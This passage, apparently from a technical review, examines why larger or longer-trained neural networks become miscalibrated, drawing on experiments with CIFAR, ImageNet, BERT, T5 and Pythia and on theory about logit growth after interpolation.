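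The comparison of losses is stronger evidence. The researchers chose each model by its performance on 1,000 held-out examples and measured its loss on a separate test set. If the chosen networks had been consistently overconfident or underconfident, the correction should have lowered their loss, but their loss rose.

Simple networks are not always well calibrated, however, even on two-class problems. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on two-class tabular problems. Multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network, ranked near the bottom by NLL and tended to do worse than a baseline that always predicts the overall class frequencies. NLL also depends on accuracy, but doing worse than this baseline points to miscalibration. The baseline is calibrated and has the highest refinement loss a classifier can have, so any loss above the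 baseline's must come from poor calibration, apart from sampling noise. The best-ranked model, TabICL, was also a neural network, but a pretrained one.

### An old network and a new one

Guo and colleagues illustrated the change since 2005 by comparing LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network from 1998, with a 110-layer residual network (ResNet), a design from 2016. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-100. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was far more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

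They also trained both networks on CIFAR-10, three other modern designs on each dataset, and two deeper networks on ImageNet. The number after each name is the network's depth, and all figures are for uncorrected probabilities.

| Dataset | Network | Error | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 1.66 |
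| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 24.9% | 12.7% | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-32 | 28.0% | 15.0% | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 26.5% | 10.4% | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 22.6% | 6.3% | 0.93 |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's error was 17 percentage points lower than LeNet's, but its ECE was more than three times as high. The ResNet had an accuracy of 72.2% and an ECE of 16.5%, and its reliability diagram shows overconfidence, so its average confidence was about 89%. A user who took its probabilities literally would expect about 11 errors in 100 images, but there would be about 28.

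On CIFAR-10, the two ECEs are much closer, at 3.0% for LeNet and 4.6% for the ResNet. But an overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The ResNet was wrong on only 6.2% of the pictures, so its ECE is about three quarters of the maximum. If all of it was overconfidence, the ResNet's probabilities implied an error rate of 1.6%, and it made almost four times that many errors. By the same calculation, LeNet made about 1.2 times as many errors as its probabilities implied. The ECE alone therefore understates how misleading an accurate network's probabilities can be about its error rate.

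Guo and colleagues make a similar point about two datasets on which their networks had an ECE below 1%. On pictures of house numbers, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.4% and an error of 2.0%. On Reuters news articles, a small text network had an ECE of 0.9% and an error of 3.0%. The ratio of ECE to error in both cases is similar to that of ResNet-152 on ImageNet, so the low ECEs don't show that these networks were unusually well calibrated.

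### Worse calibrated but better overall

The ResNet had a lower NLL than LeNet even before any correction. On CIFAR-100, its NLL corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.22 for the true class over the test set, compared with 0.19 for LeNet. On CIFAR-10, the means were 0.72 for the ResNet and 0.63 for LeNet. The ResNet was worse calibrated, but its probabilities were better overall because it was much better at telling the classes apart.

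ECE and NLL can therefore rank networks in opposite orders. On both CIFAR datasets, LeNet had the lowest ECE of the five networks and the highest NLL. Guo and colleagues obscure this when they write that NLL roughly follows the trends of ECE. They also conclude that "probabilistic error and miscalibration worsen even as classification error is reduced". This correctly describes what happened late in the training of one network, discussed below. But if "probabilistic error" means NLL, it does not describe the difference between LeNet and the ResNet, which had a higher ECE than LeNet but a lower NLL.

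Among the four modern networks on CIFAR-100, higher accuracy did not go with worse calibration. The 110-layer ResNet trained with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers at each training step, had a lower error than the same network trained without it (24.9% against 27.8%) and a lower ECE (12.7% against 16.5%). DenseNet-40, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, was also more accurate and better calibrated than the standard ResNet.

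Depth is a poor guide to calibration across datasets as well. ResNet-152's ECE on ImageNet was a third of ResNet-110's on CIFAR-100. A three-layer text network had an ECE of 8.0% when it sorted news articles into 20 categories, higher than either ImageNet network. A recurrent network had an ECE of 6.6% on movie reviews with two classes, the kind of problem studied in 2005. The datasets differ in difficulty, number of classes and amount of training data, from about 7,000 movie reviews to 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, and any of these could account for the differences in ECE.

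### Varying depth and width

To study size more directly, Guo and colleagues trained two series of ResNets on CIFAR-100. The first varied the depth and kept 64 filters in every layer. The second varied the number of filters per layer and kept the depth at 14 layers. The axes of their plots extend to 120 layers and 300 filters.

The results were similar in both series. Larger networks tended to make fewer errors, but their ECE was substantially higher. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. The ECE also rose in networks of only 14 layers, so poor calibration does not require great depth.

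The two series do not show whether depth or width matters more. Widening a network adds parameters much faster than deepening it, so an equal rise in ECE in both series would mean a much larger effect per parameter for depth than for width. Guo and colleagues plotted ECE against the number of layers and filters, and did not compare networks with equal numbers of parameters.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the trend. It inflates the ECE of less accurate networks more, so it could have hidden part of the increase but not caused it.

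Guo and colleagues suggest that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, and that larger networks can do this to a greater degree. But for the networks in the two series they plotted only error and ECE, and ECE could in principle rise because of underconfidence. The reliability diagram of the 110-layer ResNet makes overconfidence the likely cause. Without the training losses and average confidences, however, the two series establish a pattern but do not test its explanation.

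### Batch normalization

Two further experiments kept the size of the network fixed and changed how it was built or trained. In the first, Guo and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with and without batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network so that they have a standard mean and spread across each small batch of training examples. Batch normalization made the network slightly more accurate but increased its ECE. This happened at both low and high learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the parameters, and with other changes to the training settings.

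Networks with batch normalization were more accurate but worse calibrated, even though batch normalization adds very few parameters. Guo and colleagues say it is difficult to pinpoint how the technique affects a network's final predictions, and they don't offer a mechanism.

The result also complicates comparisons between old and new networks. Batch normalization dates from 2015 and helped make very deep designs such as ResNets and DenseNets practical. Comparing released networks of different depths may therefore also mean comparing networks with and without batch normalization.

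### Weight decay

Weight decay is a form of regularization, a technique that limits overfitting. It keeps the parameters small by adding a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of their squares. Guo and colleagues note that weight decay had become less common, partly because batch normalization also seemed to limit overfitting. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as those of previous years.

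They varied weight decay in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, over a scale from 0.00001 to 0.01. The only other regularization came from batch normalization and from data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training pictures. The error was lowest at an intermediate setting and higher on either side. (The text calls this "training error", but it is presumably test error, because weaker weight decay normally makes a training set easier to fit.)

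The ECE kept falling as weight decay increased well past the setting with the lowest error, and rose slightly only at the end of the range. Guo and colleagues suspect that weight decay was by then strong enough to interfere with training. Setting weight decay by accuracy alone, as was common practice, would therefore give too little of it for the best calibration.

But more weight decay is not necessarily better, since past the point of lowest error it improves ECE but reduces accuracy. The NLL would help show whether the probabilities became more useful overall, but the plot includes only error and ECE.

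The experiment also affects how the results for depth and width can be interpreted. The same 110-layer network could be better or worse calibrated depending on weight decay, so size alone does not determine its ECE. If a larger network needs more weight decay than a smaller one to stay calibrated, training both with the same amount will make the larger one look worse. In that case, stronger weight decay might have flattened the rise in ECE with depth, but Guo and colleagues did not vary depth and weight decay together.

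### Falling error and rising loss

A network's calibration can also change during training. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs (passes through the training set). They divided the learning rate by ten after 250 epochs and again after 375. At the first reduction, test error and test negative log-likelihood (NLL) both fell sharply. The test NLL then began to rise, while the test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%.

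A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network classifies 71 of 100 test pictures correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.9 in those cases and 0.1 in the other 29. Its average NLL is 0.74. After more training it classifies 73 correctly, but now gives the true class 0.99 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. The average NLL rises to 1.25, because the more extreme probabilities only slightly reduce the already small loss on correct pictures but double the loss on each error.

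Other measurements suggest that the NLL rose because the network was becoming overconfident, not because it was getting worse at separating the classes. Guo and colleagues found that the best temperature T rose throughout training on CIFAR-100, a sign of growing overconfidence. Over the same period, the entropy of the uncorrected probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, fell steadily.

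Guo and colleagues conclude from the training curve that the network gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". The curve shows that accuracy and confidence rose during the same epochs, but it doesn't establish that one required the other. Temperature scaling removes much of the overconfidence without changing any predictions.

The curve shows that when to stop training matters, because the network reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out pictures used to monitor training) at an earlier epoch than its lowest validation error. The version with the lowest error is therefore more accurate but has a higher NLL than the version with the lowest loss. Guo and colleagues relate this to the finding that very large networks with little regularization still classify new data well. In their view, such networks do overfit, but in their probabilities rather than their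 error rate.

However, they show this curve for only one network. They would have needed curves for networks of several sizes to find out whether larger networks overfit in this way sooner or more severely.

### What the design can and cannot show

Guo and colleagues write that greater capacity and weaker regularization are closely related to miscalibration, but that they "cannot claim causality". This is a little too cautious for the depth and width experiments. They varied depth with width fixed, then width with depth fixed, so a consistent rise in ECE would be an effect of size under those training conditions. The effect could still be indirect. For example, a larger network may fit the training set earlier and spend more of its training becoming overconfident. In their conclusion, they drop the caution and write that capacity, normalization and regularization have "strong effects" on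 calibration, while leaving the reasons to future work.

The comparison of LeNet with ResNet-110 is much weaker evidence about the effect of size. The two networks differ in depth, in the connections between layers and in the use of batch normalization, which did not exist when LeNet was designed. LeNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 was 11.7 points lower than ResNet-110's, but the comparison can't show how much of that difference is due to size. The contrast with the 2005 results is weaker still, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used different data with only two classes and did not measure ECE.

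All the experiments on depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay used CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 of its images, or 450 per class, few enough for a large network to fit almost completely. Networks that can't fit their training data so closely may behave differently. The depth and width experiments also don't show what happens when the training recipe changes with network size, though the weight decay results suggest that the recipe probably matters.

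Guo and colleagues also do not say how many times they trained each network, and their plots have no error bars. Two error rates they report for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 suggest that results for the same design could vary. A reliability diagram in the first version of the paper gives 30.6%, whereas the table of results in the published version gives 27.8%. With 10,000 test pictures, each rate has a standard error of only about 0.5 percentage points, so the two probably come from different training runs or settings.

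A variation of this size could not plausibly explain the difference in ECE between LeNet and the ResNet on CIFAR-100. The 1.6-point difference on CIFAR-10 is less certain. It is more than three times its standard error, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it, but retraining either network from a different random start might change it considerably. The same uncertainty applies to small differences between neighboring points in the depth and width plots, but much less to the overall rise from the smallest networks to the largest.

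## Later experiments that vary size, data and training time

After the 2017 sweeps, researchers varied size in other architectures, some with several runs per size, and also varied the amount of data and the length of training. Their results differ on whether larger networks are worse calibrated. Much of the difference depends on whether confidence grows faster than accuracy as size increases, which raises ECE. This tends to happen when a network is large relative to its training data and is trained on the same examples many times.

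### A width sweep with five runs per size

The sweep by Alnemari and colleagues is the closest recent counterpart to the 2017 width series. They trained two families of networks on CIFAR-100. One was a plain convolutional network in eight widths, and the other was MobileNetV2, a design meant to need little computation, in ten widths. They trained each of the 18 configurations five times from different random starts, for 90 runs in all. Within a family, every network had the same depth, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and data augmentation. They measured each network after its last epoch rather than selecting a better earlier version.

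| Family | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22,000 | 41.7% | 0.013 |
| Plain | 80,000 | 56.7% | 0.037 |
| Plain | 307,000 | 66.5% | 0.073 |
| Plain | 680,000 | 70.1% | 0.098 |
| Plain | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 0.110 |
| Plain | 2.7 million | 73.8% | 0.102 |
| Plain | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | 0.016 |
| MobileNetV2 | 816,000 | 63.2% | 0.038 |
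| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | 67.0% | 0.053 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 0.059 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 0.072 |

The smallest network has the lowest ECE in both families. Alnemari and colleagues write that their results "partially contradict" those Guo and colleagues reported in 2017, but both groups found small networks better calibrated. The fall in ECE in the plain family after 1.2 million parameters is new, and it is too large to come from the choice of test pictures. Testing larger networks does not seem to fully explain it either. Guo and colleagues described only a rise, although their width series probably went well past 4.7 million parameters, since a 14-layer network with 300 three-by-three filters in each layer has about ten million.

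The table also suggests that ECE fell in the plain family because accuracy kept rising after average confidence leveled off. If all of the ECE was overconfidence, as it was at 1.2 million parameters, then average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That gives 0.80 at 680,000 parameters, 0.83 at 1.2 million, and 0.84 at both 2.7 and 4.7 million. In the largest MobileNetV2 networks, by contrast, going from 9.0 to 19.8 million parameters raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points and average confidence by about 1.4.

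It is less clear why confidence stopped rising in the plain family. Alnemari and colleagues compare the rise and fall of ECE to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) reports double descent in both test error and NLL for an 18-layer ResNet of varying width on CIFAR-100. The resemblance is loose, though, because test error in the plain family fell at every step. The training recipe may also have stopped the rise, since weight decay and augmentation both limit how confident a network becomes. The largest plain network had also reached a training loss of 0.028, so more confidence could have lowered the loss only slightly.

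Longer training would help to test this. Alnemari and colleagues extended training from 200 to 400 epochs for three of the plain configurations, including the ones with 1.2 and 4.7 million parameters. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3%, but they don't report ECE for these runs. They also report how much accuracy varied between random starts, but not how much ECE varied, so small differences in the last column may mean little.

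Neither parameter count nor accuracy determines ECE across the two families. A plain network with 680,000 parameters and a MobileNetV2 with 9.0 million were both about 70% accurate, but their ECEs were 0.098 and 0.059. Alnemari and colleagues varied only width, and only on CIFAR-100.

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) reports measurements on the same dataset for MSDNet, a convolutional network with classifiers at several depths, which allow it to stop early on easy inputs. In the large version, accuracy rose from 65.1% at the first of eight classifiers to 74.9% at the last, and ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.139. From the seventh classifier to the eighth, accuracy rose by only 0.24 percentage points, while ECE rose by 0.020. The large version was also more overconfident than a small one, particularly at the later classifiers. All eight classifiers share the same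 data and training time, so differences in these don't affect the comparison. But they also share layers, so an early classifier is not equivalent to a shallow network trained separately.

### Calibration on the training data

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measured ECE on the training set as well as the test set. They began with a simple decomposition:

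test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

They call the last term the calibration generalization gap. The inequality holds for any two non-negative numbers, so it is informative only once both terms are measured.

Networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had a training ECE close to zero. This held across architectures and sizes, and even early in training, when a network still misclassified many of its training images. The calibration generalization gap stayed below the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. Test ECE should therefore be no larger than roughly the ordinary gap. A network that misclassifies 20% of its training images and 22% of its test images should have a test ECE of at most about 0.02. For a network that misclassifies 1% and 25%, test ECE could be anywhere up to about 0.24.

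Carrell and colleagues checked the relationship throughout training in ResNets, Vision Transformers, DenseNets, AlexNet (an early deep convolutional network), plain convolutional networks and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor the attention mechanism of transformers. It held in all of them on a two-class problem, and again on a ten-class problem with several sizes per family. They state both results informally and say that neither always holds.

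The ceiling is consistent with the rising part of Alnemari and colleagues' curves. By their fitted curves for the plain family, a network with ten times as many parameters had about a seventh of the training loss but 70% of the test error. The gap between training and test performance therefore widened with size, leaving more room for miscalibration.

But the ceiling does not explain the later fall. A misclassified training image has a loss of at least 0.69, so a training loss of 0.028 means an error rate of at most about 4%. The largest plain network misclassified 24.7% of the test images, which puts its ceiling above 0.2, much higher than its ECE of 0.082. A large generalization gap is therefore only weak evidence of bad calibration, although a small one is good evidence of good calibration.

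### Repeated images and fresh images

To separate the effects of network size and dataset size, Carrell and colleagues needed far more images than CIFAR-10 provides. They used CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset with 5 million training images and 1 million test images. Its creators trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, used it to produce the images and labeled them with a large classifier. The main experiments used two of the dataset's ten classes, cars and trucks.

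In one condition, networks trained for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images. In the other, they trained for just as long but on new images in every epoch, about a million in total. Carrell and colleagues used no data augmentation, so the repeated images were identical. They call a network overparameterized in the first condition and underparameterized in the second, even when it is the same small Vision Transformer, so the terms describe its size relative to the data.

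With repeated images, this Vision Transformer went through three stages:

- After 608 batches (the small groups of images used for each training step), it still made many errors on the test set but was well calibrated. Training and test ECE were both below 0.05, while test error was above 20%.
- By batch 992, test error had fallen further, but test ECE had started to rise. The network now made most of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more.
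- By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were near zero. Most predictions were in the top confidence bin, and test ECE was close to test error, the limit for an overconfident network.

The network trained only on new images had almost the same test ECE as the other network until about batch 500. After that, its test ECE stayed low while the other network's rose. At the end of training, its calibration generalization gap was close to zero.

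Carrell and colleagues also trained the network to the end on eight fixed sets of between 500 and 10,000 images. Smaller sets gave higher test error, and final ECE rose almost linearly with that error. But a network trained on fresh images had an ECE of 0.05 or less over a wide range of test errors. Memorizing a small training set, rather than high error alone, apparently makes a network overconfident.

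When researchers enlarge a network but keep the dataset and number of epochs fixed, as in the 2017 experiments and those of Alnemari and colleagues, they also increase its size relative to the data. If the dataset grew with the network, or training stopped earlier, ECE might not rise at all. Carrell and colleagues' main evidence for this comes from synthetic two-class images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the batch numbers and ECE values above should not be expected in other settings.

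In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data for five architectures, also using synthetic images. Their image generator gives an exact probability for every picture it could produce, which lets them calculate the true class probabilities. For pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, the best possible classifier would be wrong 0.23% of the time. ECE, averaged over three runs, fell as the training set grew from 100 to 10,000 images.

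On a harder set modeled on ImageNet, with up to 45,000 training images, the small network MobileNetV3 was an exception. Its ECE rose sharply between about 2,000 and 10,000 images before falling again, even though its accuracy kept rising. Khorasani and colleagues attribute this to the network's compressed design, which they believe causes it to overfit first and then reorganize.

The benefit may also depend on which data researchers add. Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT networks on different numbers of images for the same number of steps, then trained them all further on ImageNet. The amount of pretraining data had little consistent effect on calibration error. This does not necessarily conflict with Carrell and colleagues' results, because every network saw the same ImageNet images in the final stage. The networks had to predict the labels of those images, so memorizing them would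 matter most.

### Tens of thousands of architectures

A trend in one or two families of networks may reflect their designs more than size in general. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, examined a much larger set from NATS-Bench, a public collection of trained networks for research on neural architecture search (the automated design of networks). The set contains 39,234 distinct convolutional architectures, each trained on three datasets, giving 117,702 networks. Of these architectures, 32,768 share one building block and differ only in width, with eight possible numbers of filters (8 to 64) in each of five layers. The other 6,466 differ in the operations inside the block.

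The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Tao and colleagues grouped the networks of varying width by their total number of filters. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose over the first few groups and then fell, much as in Alnemari and colleagues' plain family. On ImageNet16-120, ECE rose with size. Among networks with the same width in every layer, going from 8 to 64 filters per layer raised ECE from about 3% to 8% on ImageNet16-120 but made only a modest difference on CIFAR-10.

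The true increase on ImageNet16-120 may be larger than five percentage points. Tao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the 3,000 test images for temperature scaling. With the remaining 2,400 images and 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated network could have an ECE of up to about 0.03, so the narrowest networks might have been almost perfectly calibrated.

Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers saw calibration worsen with size because of survivorship bias, since the literature tends to ignore architectures that perform badly, including small ones with poor calibration. This bias could distort a comparison of well-known networks, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 2017 sweeps, in which Guo and colleagues varied the depth or width of a single design. Tao and colleagues' own results on ImageNet16-120 also agree with the 2017 trend.

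Among networks with above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones tended to have lower ECE, but there was no clear pattern across all the networks with different building blocks. The trend among the accurate networks is partly to be expected, because an overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its error rate. At this level of accuracy, ECE may fall only because the networks make fewer errors.

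Calibration rankings depended heavily on the dataset, so an architecture that is well calibrated on one task cannot be assumed to be well calibrated on another. Tao and colleagues ranked the same architectures by ECE on each dataset and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Rankings on CIFAR-10 had little relation to those on CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets are similar. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 were negatively related. Rankings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which both have many classes, agreed better.

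ECE ranked the networks in much the same order as most other measures, including NLL and the Brier score. The main exception was a class-wise calibration error with equal-mass bins, which was negatively related to the standard measures on ImageNet16-120.

Temperature scaling almost completely changed the ranking of networks on CIFAR-10, probably in part because the networks differed mostly in average overconfidence, which scaling removes, and in part because of noise. After scaling, ECE doubled when Tao and colleagues used 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, and the rankings with 100 and 500 bins had almost nothing in common. We can learn little about architecture from ranking networks whose remaining errors are so small.

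### Transformers of different sizes

Most of these sweeps used convolutional networks. Transformers, which let each part of an input draw information from the other parts, are now more common, and researchers usually pretrain them. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) compared five sizes of BERT, a transformer for text, with between 4 million and 110 million parameters. All five had the same type of architecture and pretraining data. Dan and Roth then trained each model for two to four epochs on six classification tasks and averaged the results over five runs.

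The table gives ECE on four of the tasks. The model predicts how two sentences are logically related in SNLI and MNLI, whether a movie review is positive in SST-2, and whether two questions mean the same thing in QQP.

| Layers and units per layer | SNLI | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 128 | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 4 and 256 | 3.6% | 4.8% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 4 and 512 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
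| 8 and 512 | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| 12 and 768 | 2.7% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 1.5% |

ECE rose throughout on SST-2, rose and then fell on SNLI, and was lowest for the largest model on QQP. SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, while the other three have between 364,000 and 549,000, so the steady rise occurred where the models were largest relative to the data. That fits Carrell and colleagues' account. CoLA, a grammar test with fewer than 9,000 training examples, fits it less well because ECE peaked at a middle size. Sampling noise also makes the differences between neighboring model sizes unreliable, since the SST-2 test set has 911 sentences and the CoLA test set only 532.

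*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) varies more factors and covers a wider range of sizes. The researchers trained T5, another text transformer, in four sizes up to 3 billion parameters. In separate experiments, they varied the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of trainable parameters. They distinguish two states. In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy has leveled off but confidence keeps rising, so ECE increases.

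This distinction helps explain why studies of language models have reached opposite conclusions about size. On a difficult benchmark, larger models are still much more accurate, and their accuracy can rise as fast as their confidence or faster. On the Yahoo dataset of questions sorted by topic, accuracy had already leveled off, so increasing the size of T5 mainly raised its confidence, and its ECE rose. The same model family can therefore appear to become better or worse calibrated with size, depending on how hard the test is.

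Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that these models do not learn to become calibrated at all, partly because larger models were always more confident in their wrong answers. Confidence in wrong answers matters to users, but it can rise without any loss of calibration, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, a classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A better classifier that gives 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but it is much more confident when it is wrong.

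Pretraining resembles Carrell and colleagues' condition with fresh images, because the text is so plentiful and varied. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested Pythia, a family of eight language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every model on the same text in the same order, which makes the family unusually well controlled. The task, as in training, was to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). ECE was below 0.1 at every size, and size made only a small difference.

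Zhu and colleagues also followed a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters through training. Its ECE fell early and then stayed low while accuracy continued to improve, unlike the ECE of the Vision Transformer trained on 10,000 repeated images. They suggest that training on a large and diverse set of text makes it hard for a model to become overconfident about ordinary writing, but they did not test this by training a model on less text.

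Larger pretrained image classifiers can also be better calibrated. *Plex* (2022), a study of ways to make pretrained models more reliable, reports that average ECE fell as Vision Transformers grew from small to base to large. Average ECE was also lower for models pretrained on JFT, a very large image collection, than for those pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-21K. By contrast, Minderer and colleagues found that pretraining data had only a weak effect on calibration in BiT networks. The comparison in *Plex* is less controlled, because JFT and ImageNet-21K differ in content as well as size.

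A direct test of the role of relative size would vary a transformer's size and the amount of its training data together, and measure ECE for each combination. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) varied both factors in ResNets and Vision Transformers, but measured uncertainty rather than calibration. One of its measures was epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from limited knowledge, which it estimated from how much the predictions of several versions of a network disagreed. In Vision Transformers, epistemic uncertainty fell as the models grew. This is a sign of overconfidence only if accuracy did not improve enough to justify the closer agreement, and measures of uncertainty alone cannot show whether it did.

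## Theory: why training can make a larger network overconfident

The experiments on repeated and fresh images suggest that networks become overconfident when they can memorize their training data and keep training afterwards. This may happen because, as Guo and colleagues suggested, a network that already classifies its training cases correctly can still lower its training loss, the NLL, by becoming more confident. It does this by scaling up all its logits, which also raises its confidence on new cases, including the ones it gets wrong.

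### How logits grow after interpolation

If the true class's logit is ahead by 1 in a two-class training case, the true class has a probability of 0.73 and the NLL is 0.31. Doubling all the logits widens the gap to 2 and lowers the NLL to 0.13, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.02. Scaling up the logits of a correctly classified case always lowers its NLL, which never reaches zero. On a misclassified case, where the true class is behind by 1, the first doubling raises the NLL from 1.31 to 2.13. A few training errors are therefore enough to keep the logits from growing without limit. This limit disappears at interpolation, when the network classifies its whole training set correctly.

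Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the logits then grow. They studied linear classifiers, whose logits are weighted sums of the input features, on data that such a classifier can separate without error. The training method was gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. They proved that after t steps the weights are approximately

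w(t) ≈ ŵ · log t,

where ŵ is a fixed vector. It defines the max-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training cases. The logarithm appears because a training case with a logit gap of s affects the next step only in proportion to e⁻ˢ, so each further increase takes longer than the last. Training for ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3 to the gap of the cases nearest the boundary. Meanwhile, the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

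The direction of the weights also changes, but even more slowly, so accuracy on new data can keep improving long after the training error has reached zero. The loss on new data nevertheless rises if the max-margin classifier gets even one validation case wrong, because the loss on that case grows with log t, and eventually so does the total.

Soudry and colleagues extended the proof to softmax classifiers with several classes. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual, and tracked the size of the weights in its last layer.

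| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weights grew by roughly 2 for each doubling of training time, as expected for logarithmic growth. Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell. If misclassified pictures accounted for nearly all the loss at the end, their average loss was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports a similar pattern in another deep network, where the test NLL rose only because of misclassified pictures while the average NLL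 of correctly classified ones kept falling.

When validation loss rises, the model is getting worse for anyone who acts on its probabilities, unless a later correction such as temperature scaling shrinks the logits again. Soudry and colleagues write that the rising loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse", which is true for someone who uses only the predicted labels.

### A worked example

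A simplified network shows how loss and calibration come apart. Suppose there are two classes, and in every case the two logits differ by 1 before a common factor s multiplies them. On the training set, the higher logit always belongs to the true class. On the test set, it does so in 90% of cases. Confidence is then 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for every prediction, and the test NLL is

0.9 · ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) + 0.1 · ln(1 + eˢ).

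| s | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.169 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The test NLL is lowest at s = ln 9, or about 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy. Below that value the network is underconfident, and above it overconfident. The training NLL has no such minimum. If training changes only s, starting from zero, then training with small gradient steps takes about 15 times as long to reach s = 5 as to reach 2.2, so most of a long training run happens past the point of best calibration.

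As s grows, confidence approaches 1 and the ECE approaches the test error, 0.10. Carrell and colleagues note that, in general, the ECE of an overparameterized network approaches its test error if the network is trained indefinitely with cross-entropy. Their own networks did not quite reach this limit. They suggest that the finite training time, a nonzero final learning rate and the binning used to compute the ECE may have contributed.

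The example also shows why a network that makes training errors is less overconfident. Suppose that 5% of the training cases are on the wrong side, by the same gap. The training NLL is then lowest at s = ln 19, or about 2.9, where confidence is 0.95 and so matches training accuracy. With 90% test accuracy, the test ECE is 0.05. In this simple case, it equals the generalization gap (test error minus training error), which Carrell and colleagues observed to be a ceiling on test ECE.

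### Two opposite effects of size

Larger networks reach interpolation sooner, and small ones may never reach it. A linear classifier can separate the training cases under any labeling if their feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as cases. Deep networks have no equally simple threshold, but extra parameters generally make a training set easier to fit. With a fixed number of epochs, a larger network therefore spends more of its training raising its confidence on cases it already classifies correctly.

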